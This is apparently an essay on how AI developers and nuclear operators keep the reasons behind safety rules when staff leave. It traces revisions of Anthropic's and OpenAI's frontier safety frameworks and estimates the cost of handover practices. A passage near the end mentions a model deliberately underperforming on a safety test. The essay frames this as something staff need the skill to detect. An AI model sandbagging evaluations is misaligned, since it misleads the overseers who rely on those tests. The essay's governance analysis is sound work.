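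A successor could memorise all of this the night before. Her understanding is better tested by a question that the record does not answer directly, such as what she would check before the plant runs both pumps from one outlet. It also helps to ask her the same kind of question before the handover begins, because a score of 80 per cent afterwards is little evidence that the mentoring worked if she would have scored 75 per cent without it.

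A short test can miss a gap. If a successor cannot explain a quarter of her limits, she still has about a 6 per cent chance of answering all ten questions correctly on a randomly chosen test. With thirty questions, that chance is close to zero. Thirty explanations at ten minutes each would take five hours, which seems reasonable for a critical post but not for every employee. The operator could repeat a smaller test a year later, since people forget reasons they never use.

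### Working without the expert

Explaining a rule is a poor test of skill, so a team also needs to handle a difficult case while the expert is away. The expert designs the case in advance and writes down the signs they would look for. The team then works through it on a simulator or on paper, while observers record which signs the team notices, what it decides, and each time somebody says they would normally call the expert. Afterwards, the expert goes through the notes with the team. A plant should not run this test on live safety equipment, where a mistake could do harm.

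Rare cases are the most useful, because the team has probably already learned to deal with common ones. For example, a breakdown that happens once in ten years is a better choice than a routine pump fault. The observers should also check whether one person solved the whole problem, since the plant would then still depend on a single expert.

Nuclear companies already accept this kind of testing for some staff. People who run the controls of a US reactor must regularly pass written and simulator tests to keep their licences. Those tests do not cover the engineers who set the operating limits or the managers who approve changes to them. As South Ukraine's audit suggested, a plant may be more likely to lose the knowledge of specialists it does not test than that of the staff it already tests.

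### Reconstructing a decision from the files

The last test checks the archive. The operator chooses an important decision, preferably one whose participants still work there, and gives the files to an engineer who was not involved. She has perhaps two days to find out what the participants decided, which alternatives they rejected, what they assumed and what should make a successor reconsider the decision. The participants then mark her answers.

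If she cannot find a reason, the participants can write it down while they still remember it. If she finds a plausible but wrong one, they should correct the record. The operator needs to run this test before the participants have all left, because nobody else can check her answers.

In Laurent Karsenty's 1996 experiment, which was fairly close to this test, a design record answered fewer than half of the designers' questions. An operator with a similar result could sort the unanswered questions by type. If most concern rejected alternatives, for example, it could add a heading for these to its template, then repeat the test on a decision recorded with the new template to see whether people had filled in that section usefully.

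The same approach would suit software that searches old records. According to FedScoop, the NRC's chief AI officer has said she does not want next year's success story to be that the agency deployed five more AI tools. The agency could judge such a tool by its results by asking two similar groups of new employees to reconstruct the reasons for the same old decisions, with only one group using the tool. It could then compare how many correct and how many invented reasons each group reports.

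## What AI developers record and hand over now

An outsider can try a version of this archive test on an AI developer by picking a rule in its frontier safety framework and looking for a published reason for it. The result shows how much a newcomer could learn from the public record without asking anyone. The test doesn't cover internal files, and a company that publishes nothing about handovers may still do them well.

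### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the first framework of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in less than five months.

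Anthropic (2026) keeps the earlier versions on its updates page, with marked-up comparisons for most of the small revisions. The page has no comparison for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, although so much changed that one might have been unreadable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also ends with a changelog. The policy commits the company to recording how each version differs from the last. The company often records the reasons too, though it doesn't commit to doing so. The table shows four changes.

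| Provision | Change | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full rounds of testing | October 2024: maximum interval extended from three months to six | Teams were testing often instead of improving their tests |
| Theft of models by insiders | May 2025: the security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main weapons threat involves many users |
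| Pausing development | February 2026: general commitment dropped | A company that paused alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | February 2026: removed | None in the policy or the accompanying post |

The reason for the change on insiders is the most useful to a successor, because it includes an assumption that someone can check. Leaving out employees who could steal a model might be reasonable if there were only 20 of them, but less so if the company grew and there were 400. The changelog doesn't give a number at which Anthropic should reconsider, but a newcomer who read it would at least know to count the employees who could steal a model.

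The recorded reason for a change may be good but incomplete. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first applied this level of safeguards, called ASL-3. The changelog omits the timing, so a reader can't tell whether the approaching deadline influenced the decision.

The case in the last row of the table resembles the six-day repair limit that disappeared from US nuclear specifications. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that radiological and nuclear risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, new evidence about those risks would be a reason to restore the category. If Anthropic removed it for another reason, such as finding the risks too hard to test, a successor would need to look for a better test.

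Anthropic keeps fuller records of some of its non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former goals in their original wording. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past Anthropic's safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report such weaknesses. Anthropic recorded when it set the goal (February 2026), why it expected to need the system, its "moderate confidence" of success and the target date of January 2027. It completed the goal in October 2026. A newcomer can therefore compare what the company expected with what happened, which is much harder for most of the policy's thresholds.

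### The commitment to pause

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this wording.

The July 2026 version contains narrower commitments. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay development until its own are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

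Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused and the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would be less able to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

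These reasons are clear enough for a successor to argue with. They explain why Anthropic changed the commitment in 2026, but not what the people who wrote it in 2023 meant by it, which is still disputed. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this exception to cases where another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's changelog for that version lists "the most notable changes" but omits this one, so someone who relied on it would have missed the clearest early sign of the 2026 rewrite.

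Under Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy* (the May 2025 version), if the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would promptly take temporary measures to reduce the risk to acceptable levels.

Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding. They think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic for its openness, but argues that it broke promises others had relied on.

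The nearest thing to a published record of the original intent is a post that accompanied version 3.0, in which Anthropic (2026) described what it had hoped the 2023 policy would do:

- push its own staff to finish safeguards, by making them a condition of training and launching models
- encourage other developers to adopt similar policies
- build agreement about the risks when models crossed a threshold
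- give governments time to help with safeguards that no company could provide alone.

Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked and the other two had not. The assessment is frank, and nothing suggests it is inaccurate. But the company wrote it two and a half years later to justify a change, when it would have been easy to remember the hopes that fitted the new policy and forget the others. The assessment is therefore closer to a later reconstruction of the company's reasoning than to a record made at the time.

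The account also leaves out what Anthropic intended to do if governments did not help it meet the hardest requirements, which is what a successor would most want to know. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet them alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time they applied. It had to address the lack of that help in its 2026 rewrite. A dated note from 2023 could show what Anthropic originally intended, but it is not publicly known whether the company has one.

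### Working out what a threshold means

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times and has kept better records of these changes. The threshold is meant to identify when AI systems have begun to speed up AI research so much that progress could run out of control. In 2025 the company had two thresholds, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 replaced them with a single threshold, reached when a model could compress two years of progress into one.

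Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the researchers' productivity or the progress itself. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress and gave an example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and their methods also become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective computing power grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

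The July revision covered a case in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress might only continue at its usual rate. Anthropic said the threshold is "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help to build better ones at an accelerating pace, and admitted that this had been difficult to define.

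That explanation is a good record of intent because the people who wrote it were still working on the rule. A successor can use it to judge cases that the rule's wording does not cover.

The threshold was still difficult to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the subject, and the independent testing organisation METR reviewed the company's analysis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

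Five days later, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

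The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". The changelog does not explain why an expected doubling counts, but the likely reason is that a company would be late with its safeguards if it waited to observe one. A successor who didn't realise this might delete "or expect" as a source of confusion.

### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's main policy is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) described the first version as a "living document", and AGORA, an outside archive, keeps a copy. The second version, published in April 2025, has a section on internal governance and appendices for a change log and for how the company makes decisions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gave general reasons for the update, such as focusing on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for reducing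 them.

Some of the changes need more explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The exception for rivals is probably a large relaxation. The risk labels are harder to compare, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas "high" in the new version describes what a model can do before them. A successor who compared only the labels could easily misjudge how much the rule had changed.

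OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is also hard to follow. In 2025 it removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control.

The company may not have changed its mind about manipulation. OpenAI (2026) presented the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit California and EU law, and the document lists the same four risks as the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. Someone new to the job would have to read both documents, and know why both exist, to understand how OpenAI treats manipulation.

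Outside trackers can help establish when a text changed. ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's web page for the governance framework from 7 and 9 September 2026, and found changes only to formatting and related links. Such a comparison would show whether a company had quietly deleted a commitment, but not why.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind assigned approval of safety plans to committees, such as its AGI Safety Council, rather than to a single officer. A committee should lose knowledge more slowly because its members are unlikely to leave all at once, but it may be harder to find the member who remembers why a threshold was set. It is not publicly known how these three companies pass on such knowledge internally.

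### Who takes over

Anthropic's policy requires it to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposes changes, approves relevant decisions about models and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". When a threshold is hard to interpret, as the one for automated research is, these calls could matter as much as the policy's text. The July 2026 version does not name the officer or require a deputy, a handover or a record of the officer's interpretations, though Anthropic may do all of these things anyway.

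Anthropic shares some of the reasoning more widely. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Before July 2026 all staff with ordinary clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely as the company grew. Giving the report to 200 people is still good protection against losing it, but few of them will know which arguments Anthropic considered and left out.

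The role has changed hands publicly once. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer. Both were co-founders, so Kaplan presumably knew the company and its policy well. McCandlish also stayed at Anthropic, and two years later he wrote that he led much of its safety work, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Kaplan could therefore have asked him about old decisions after the handover. Whether they had a formal overlap or wrote anything down for the handover is not public.

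The 2026 rewrite had a different leader, Holden Karnofsky, who, as thezvi points out, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. A newcomer may notice problems that the people who wrote a rule are reluctant to admit. Karnofsky also published a detailed explanation of his reasoning. But he could learn what the original writers had intended only from their records or by asking them, and at least McCandlish was still available to ask.

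Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team had worked on controlling future AI systems, and the company moved its remaining members into other research groups. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over leadership of the company's alignment work but left for Anthropic in August. Two changes of leader within three months would make any handover difficult. It is not known what Leike passed on to Schulman, or Schulman to his successors, though other members of the team may have kept much of the knowledge.

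A reorganisation can also move knowledge within a company without anyone leaving. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was adding more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. This should strengthen the safety teams, but the newcomers have to learn why existing safeguards work as they do, and the teams they leave may lose people who understood how those safeguards fit into training. A British nuclear operator would have to assess such a move under Licence Condition 36 if it might affect safety. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic carried out a similar review.

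### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a company restricts access to any model that scores above 60 per cent on a biology test, then raises the limit to 70. The law requires the company to justify the change if it is material, but not to explain why it originally chose 60. The bases documents for US nuclear plants, by contrast, give the reasons for the original limits.

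Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a changelog with every update to their safety framework, giving the version number, the date, and how and why they changed the text. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It helps companies meet legal duties that have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to publish a framework, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

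These laws may not apply to the document a company's staff use to make decisions. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, describes that framework as weaker, with no binding rules on internal use of models. If the legal duty to justify changes covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could rewrite the policy without having to publish a reason. So far it has usually published reasons anyway, but future management could stop doing so.

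## Choosing practices for an AI developer and estimating their cost

Since the law leaves so much to the companies, an AI developer has to decide which nuclear practices to adopt. Its staff are more likely to leave without warning than a nuclear plant's, its policies change faster, and no regulator can refuse a change. But its safety rules are so recent that it can probably still ask the people who wrote them.

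An AI developer may need a safety employee's knowledge soon after that person leaves, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety work and had been at the company since 2021, resigned in July. Saachi Jain, who had already managed safety work there, took over temporarily, and the safety department began reporting to a vice-president for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. Jain's experience should have helped, and Heidecke may have left good notes, but staff working on the rewrite could no longer count on being able to ask him why the old text set a particular limit.

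### Which practices fit

The table gives a rough judgement of each practice.

| Practice | What it needs | Does an AI developer have it? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording reasons | Authors who remember them | Probably, as most rules are under three years old | Good |
| Handover file and named deputy | A few minutes a week | Yes | Good |
| Testing successors | Somebody who can mark the answers | Yes, while the authors are within reach | Good |
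| Interviewing experts | Time before the expert leaves | Only if interviews don't wait for a resignation | Good, if early |
| Auditing posts | Expected leaving dates and knowledge scores | Scores, but few reliable dates | Needs altering |
| Reviewing changes | An independent person who can refuse | A board, but no regulator | Needs altering |
| Paid overlap | Notice, and a successor already in place | Sometimes | Needs altering |
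| Mentoring over several years | Two people who both stay | Often not | Poor |

Recording the reasons for policies suits an AI developer best, because each revision already brings together the people who know why the policy is changing. A developer could use the kind of decision record that software engineers keep on file even after a decision changes, and require one before any provision takes effect. This requirement should also cover administrative provisions, which the US nuclear requirement leaves out.

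A record of intent also helps when people can read a rule in two ways. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that one round of tests had finished three days late, partly because the policy defined the testing interval ambiguously. It had also replaced some placeholder test tasks, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. Neither lapse seems serious, but if Anthropic had recorded the purpose of the interval, the testing team could have judged whether three days mattered.

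An AI developer would do better to interview experts soon after important decisions, such as a disputed judgement that a model had not crossed a threshold, than to wait for a resignation. A nuclear plant can wait until an expert is a year or two from retirement, but an AI developer that waits may get only two weeks with someone who is busy preparing to leave. The critical decision method should work well in these interviews because the expert would be describing a recent decision.

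The main change managers need to make to the audit is to drop its attrition score. If they assume that anybody might leave this year, they can rank posts by how much harm a sudden departure would do and how many colleagues know the same things. They should also repeat the audit after a reorganisation, because an annual register would have missed much of what happened at OpenAI that summer.

Long mentoring works poorly at an AI developer because the expert or the successor may well leave before it ends. If each employee has a 25 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both stay for two years is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32 per cent. At a plant where the annual chance of leaving is 5 per cent, the chance that both stay is about 81 per cent. An AI developer can still use mentoring, but each pair should choose work it can finish in a few months, such as designing and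 running one full round of tests. Bringing an expert back on contract is also harder than in nuclear power, because a former AI researcher may be working for a competitor.

Somebody has to take the regulator's place in reviewing changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the company's directors. OpenAI's governance framework also has a section on updating the document and approving changes. These procedures provide a check, but directors who meet a few times a year may not know what to ask. They could review proposals better if each one came with the reason for the existing rule, the reason for changing it, and a page of objections from somebody outside the team that wants the change.

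Developers could also extend checks they already pay for. Anthropic commits to hiring a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass it even if nobody remembered why the procedures existed. The reviewer could partly test for this in a day by choosing ten provisions at random and asking the company for the reason behind each.

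Commercial pressure is a problem for every practice in the table because retention plans, unlike launches, usually have no deadline. The best protection is probably to attach the work to a step that staff cannot skip. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. A reviewer at either point could ask for the recorded reason behind each limit the decision relies on.

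Some reasons are also dangerous to share. A full explanation of a biological weapons threshold might describe which steps a novice finds hardest and how much a model helps with each. A developer can split such a record so that all safety staff can read the hazard, the assumptions and the conditions for reconsideration, but only a small group can read the evidence. The developer should state in the open part that a closed part exists and which post-holder can grant access to it. Otherwise, a successor may assume that they have read everything. Anthropic similarly discloses each redaction in its public Risk Reports and tries to give a brief reason.

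### A sample record for one threshold

The record below covers Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research as it stood in July 2026. Entries in the middle column come from the company's published texts unless marked as inferred or suggested. The last column lists the questions a successor would still have to ask.

| Field | Entry | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress to double, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. | Who drafted it |
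| Hazard | Automated research could make other threats, such as AI-assisted weapons and sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. | Which threats Anthropic expects first |
| Evidence at the time | By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out an earlier version of the threshold, and thought its assessments too subjective. | What data, if any, led it to choose a doubling |
| Alternatives rejected | Doubling researchers' productivity, because this may not double progress. Counting AI tools that only offset a slowdown, because progress might not accelerate. A fixed list of safeguards, because it would be too rigid. | Whether it considered other multiples, such as 1.5 or 3 |
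| Assumptions (inferred) | Staff can measure overall AI progress. They can separate the effect of automation from that of extra employees and computing power. | How confident Anthropic is in either |
| Conditions for reconsideration | None published for this threshold. Suggested: review it if informed people cannot agree whether the company has crossed it, or if research in another field, such as robotics, becomes easy to automate. | Any internal conditions |
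| Owner | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy and proposes changes with the chief executive. | The officer's deputy, if there is one |
| Status | Reconstructed from published texts, not written by the people who set the threshold. | Any original record |

More of this table can be filled in from published texts than would be possible for most provisions, because Anthropic explained its revisions of the threshold unusually well. But Anthropic has not published a reason for choosing a doubling, which is the part of the rule that a successor is most likely to want to change.

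The missing reasons already matter. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. A commentary by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports these figures and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. But the estimated range extends well below a doubling as well as well above it.

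The answer could depend on which models to count and what to compare with. According to thezvi, an estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 when more unreleased models were included. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest such rate over at least three generations of models. If AI tools had already made progress 20 per cent faster during METR's comparison period, an estimate of 1.7 would be 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04 times the unaided rate, just over the threshold.

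A recorded purpose can help a successor decide which models to include. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the onset of rapid self-improvement, and its researchers can use a model before the public does. Leaving out unreleased models would therefore delay the warning, so a successor who knew the purpose would probably include them. The purpose does not settle how much AI help makes a period unsuitable for comparison, so the successor would need to ask the people who wrote the threshold or find their notes.

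### A first-year budget

The budget below illustrates the cost of these practices for a hypothetical developer with 40 posts that matter for its safety policies. The hours are assumptions, not measurements from any company.

| Practice | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 40 posts at 2 hours | 80 |
| Interviews | 6 experts at 30 hours, including preparation and editing | 180 |
| Recording reasons | 60 provisions at 6 hours | 360 |
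| Overlap | 4 leavers at 4 weeks | 640 |
| Mentoring | 6 pairs at 200 hours | 1,200 |
| Change reviews | 10 reviews at 20 hours | 200 |
| Test of understanding | 1 test | 100 |
| **Total** | | **2,760** |

At 1,800 working hours a year, this is about 1.5 full-time posts, or just under 4 per cent of the 40 people's working time. The overlap figure includes only one person's hours, because the company would have paid somebody to do the job anyway. The mentoring figure includes both people's hours, at about two hours a week each for 50 weeks.

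Pay for AI researchers varies too much for one salary to suit every developer. If we also assume a full-time post costs $500,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, the programme costs about $767,000. Developers can adjust this total for their own costs by adding or subtracting about $153,000 for every $100,000 difference in the cost of a post.

The next table changes the main assumptions.

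| Assumption | Hours | Full-time posts | Cost at $500,000 a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 2,760 | 1.5 | $767,000 |
| 10 people leave, each with an overlap | 3,720 | 2.1 | $1,033,000 |
| 4 people leave, none with an overlap | 2,120 | 1.2 | $589,000 |
| Each mentoring pair needs 400 hours | 3,960 | 2.2 | $1,100,000 |
| Each reason takes 20 hours to record | 3,600 | 2.0 | $1,000,000 |
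| 10 overlaps, 400-hour pairs and 20-hour records | 5,760 | 3.2 | $1,600,000 |

The original budget is based on only 10 per cent of the 40 people leaving. If 25 per cent left, as in the mentoring example, the company would lose ten people, and overlapping each of them with a successor would take more than two full-time posts' worth of time. The row in the table with the fewest hours is the most worrying, because the company saves 640 hours only by losing its chance to hand over the work. A manager who judged the programme by the hours it used could mistake this for efficiency.

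Mentoring and overlap take two-thirds of the hours in the original budget, while recording reasons takes 13 per cent. Nuclear operators likewise found that skill is slow to pass on, while reasons take fairly little effort to keep. The hours spent on mentoring are also at greater risk of being lost. If each person has a 25 per cent chance of leaving during the year, both members of a pair will stay about 56 per cent of the time, so on average fewer than four of the six pairs would finish.

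The six hours for each reason include time for the author to draft a page, for a colleague who wasn't involved to ask questions, and for the author to answer them. The same page might take 20 hours if the author has left and somebody has to search old messages and ring former colleagues. On these assumptions, waiting until the authors have left would add 840 hours for the 60 provisions, which is more than all the overlaps would take.

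The work should take less time in the second year, because most of the reasons need recording only once. If a quarter of the provisions change, the company would need to write 15 new records, which would take 90 hours instead of the first year's 360. The reduction would be smaller at a developer that keeps rewriting its entire policy.

### A cheaper minimum

A company that will not pay for 1.5 posts could start with the practices that still work when somebody leaves without notice:

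- a one-hour audit of each of the 40 posts (40 hours)
- written reasons for the 20 most important provisions (120 hours)
- interviews with the three people whose departure would do most harm (90 hours)
- a weekly 15-minute update between each of six post-holders and a deputy (144 hours)
- a short written check of each of ten changes against the recorded reasons (40 hours)
- one attempt by a newcomer to reconstruct an old decision from the files, with the participants marking the answers (30 hours).

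This comes to 464 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time post. At $500,000 per post, it would cost about $129,000, one-sixth as much as the full programme.

The minimum set preserves reasons and current commitments much better than skill. A deputy who hears a weekly update will know which tests are late, but may not be able to tell when a model is deliberately underperforming on one. If the audit finds that only one person can do that, the company should pay for at least one mentoring pair, even though the 200 hours of mentoring would raise the cost of the minimum set by more than 40 per cent.

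A company with even less time could begin by recording the reasons for whatever it changes next. The people involved are already together and remember the arguments, and the extra work for one provision takes less than a day.

### Delay

Delay probably costs a company racing to release models more than the staff hours do. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision precautionary and said no incident had prompted it.

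Those delays are for safeguards and alignment work, and record-keeping would cause much shorter ones. But even a short delay can be expensive. If a new model would earn $20 million a day, a review that delayed its launch by a day would cost about 26 times as much as the entire retention programme. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the model a day later instead.

A developer can avoid most of this by starting reviews early and setting different rules for changes that tighten safeguards and changes that loosen them. A change that tightens a safeguard can take effect at once, with the record due within two weeks. A change that loosens one should wait for the record, because the reasons for the old rule are most useful before the company gives it up. Managers will least want these changes delayed, so they would need to agree to the rule before any launch depends on it.

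### Legal exposure

Candid records can also hurt a company in court. In US civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, including internal notes. A line such as "we chose 60 per cent because 50 would have delayed the launch" might honestly describe a reasonable compromise, but a lawyer for someone harmed by the model could use it to argue that the company put the launch ahead of safety.

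The exposure is greater for a company with public shareholders, because it must also be careful about what it tells investors. Zinner reports that Anthropic first stated in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, then announced in a second amendment that it had. If someone at the company had argued in an internal record months earlier that it had already met the threshold, shareholders could use that record to claim that the company had misled them. The record might show only that informed people disagreed.

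Staff who fear that their records could be used in a lawsuit will write bland ones or none. Training them to write down facts, reasons and disagreements without guessing at colleagues' motives would be more useful than sending everything to a lawyer, since legal privilege in the US generally protects requests for legal advice, not ordinary business records copied to the legal department. The company should also decide in advance how long it keeps drafts, and stop deleting them when it expects a lawsuit.

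Having no records carries a legal risk too. A company that cannot explain why it chose a threshold may look careless. A dated note showing that it weighed the alternatives could be its best defence. Whether keeping records raises or lowers the overall legal risk will depend on the case and the country, so the budget has no figure for it. A developer should get legal advice on the template before staff fill in 60 copies.

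### Security

A collection of reasons would be useful to a thief because it would show which dangers a developer's tests do not cover and which safeguards its own staff consider weak. Competitors would also value it, particularly the records on automated research.

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how much a company may want to withhold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat reports.

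METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An internal record could include a similar table, so that a new employee without access to the evidence would at least know what kind of evidence the company had and could ask a colleague with access whether it was still valid.

Each restriction also makes the record less useful. If only five people can read the evidence for a threshold, few others can notice that it has gone out of date. A developer could reduce this risk by having one of the five reread the evidence whenever it changes the threshold or releases a much more capable model. That person would tell the rest of the safety staff only whether the conclusion still stands.

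### False confidence

A well-kept record can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The company later found that it had run 133 million conversations on those platforms with its biological weapons filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But it changed its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

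A rationale record written in February would probably have had the same gap, because its writers could list only the assumptions they knew they were making, and nobody seems to have considered whether filters mattered on the rating platforms. Eight completed fields might also have led a successor to look less carefully than an empty page would have.

One partial remedy is to add a field where writers list what they did not examine. An entry such as "We checked the public product and the programming interface, but no internal tools" would have prompted a reader to ask about the contractors' platforms. The company should also keep the mistaken version beside the corrected one, as evidence of what its reviews tend to miss.

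### When leaders weaken a rule they understand

All of these practices address forgetting. A critic could object that the greater danger at an AI developer is a leader who remembers why a rule exists and drops it because it has become expensive. The manager of the invented plant might also know about the whirlpool and still lower the tank's limit to save money. Knowledge retention cannot prevent either decision.

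This objection is largely right. When Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause, its leaders knew what the commitment was for and published a long explanation. When OpenAI allowed for the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, it was responding to competition, and interviewing departing experts would not have changed that. Spending $767,000 on retention does very little to protect a developer against its own incentives.

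A record can still make it harder for a company to misrepresent why it is relaxing a rule. Companies relax rules because they have new evidence about the danger, because the rule was impractical, or because keeping it would help competitors. Anthropic has given reasons of all three kinds in explaining why it excluded insiders from a security standard, reduced how often it tests and dropped its general commitment to pause. A template could require whoever proposes a change to state which kind of reason applies. If the original record lists the evidence that would justify a higher threshold and none of it has appeared, the proposer would find it harder to claim that new evidence supports the change.

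Anthropic has made a promise of this kind about the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, saying it will try to avoid making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Outsiders can check whether it keeps the promise because it archives former goals in their original wording. Extending the promise to its thresholds would take almost no staff time, but Anthropic would give up some freedom to change them.

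Critics have already made use of old policy texts. After OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quoted the first version's definition of a critical risk to argue that the category still belonged there. The definition covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Readers could see from the old text what the company had given up, but the text gave them no way to reverse the decision.

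The effect of a record inside a company depends largely on who may read it and what they can do about it. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But if the board properly approves a weaker rule, staff have no breach to report. An employee who objects would need another route, such as a right to attach a dissent to the proposal before the directors vote.

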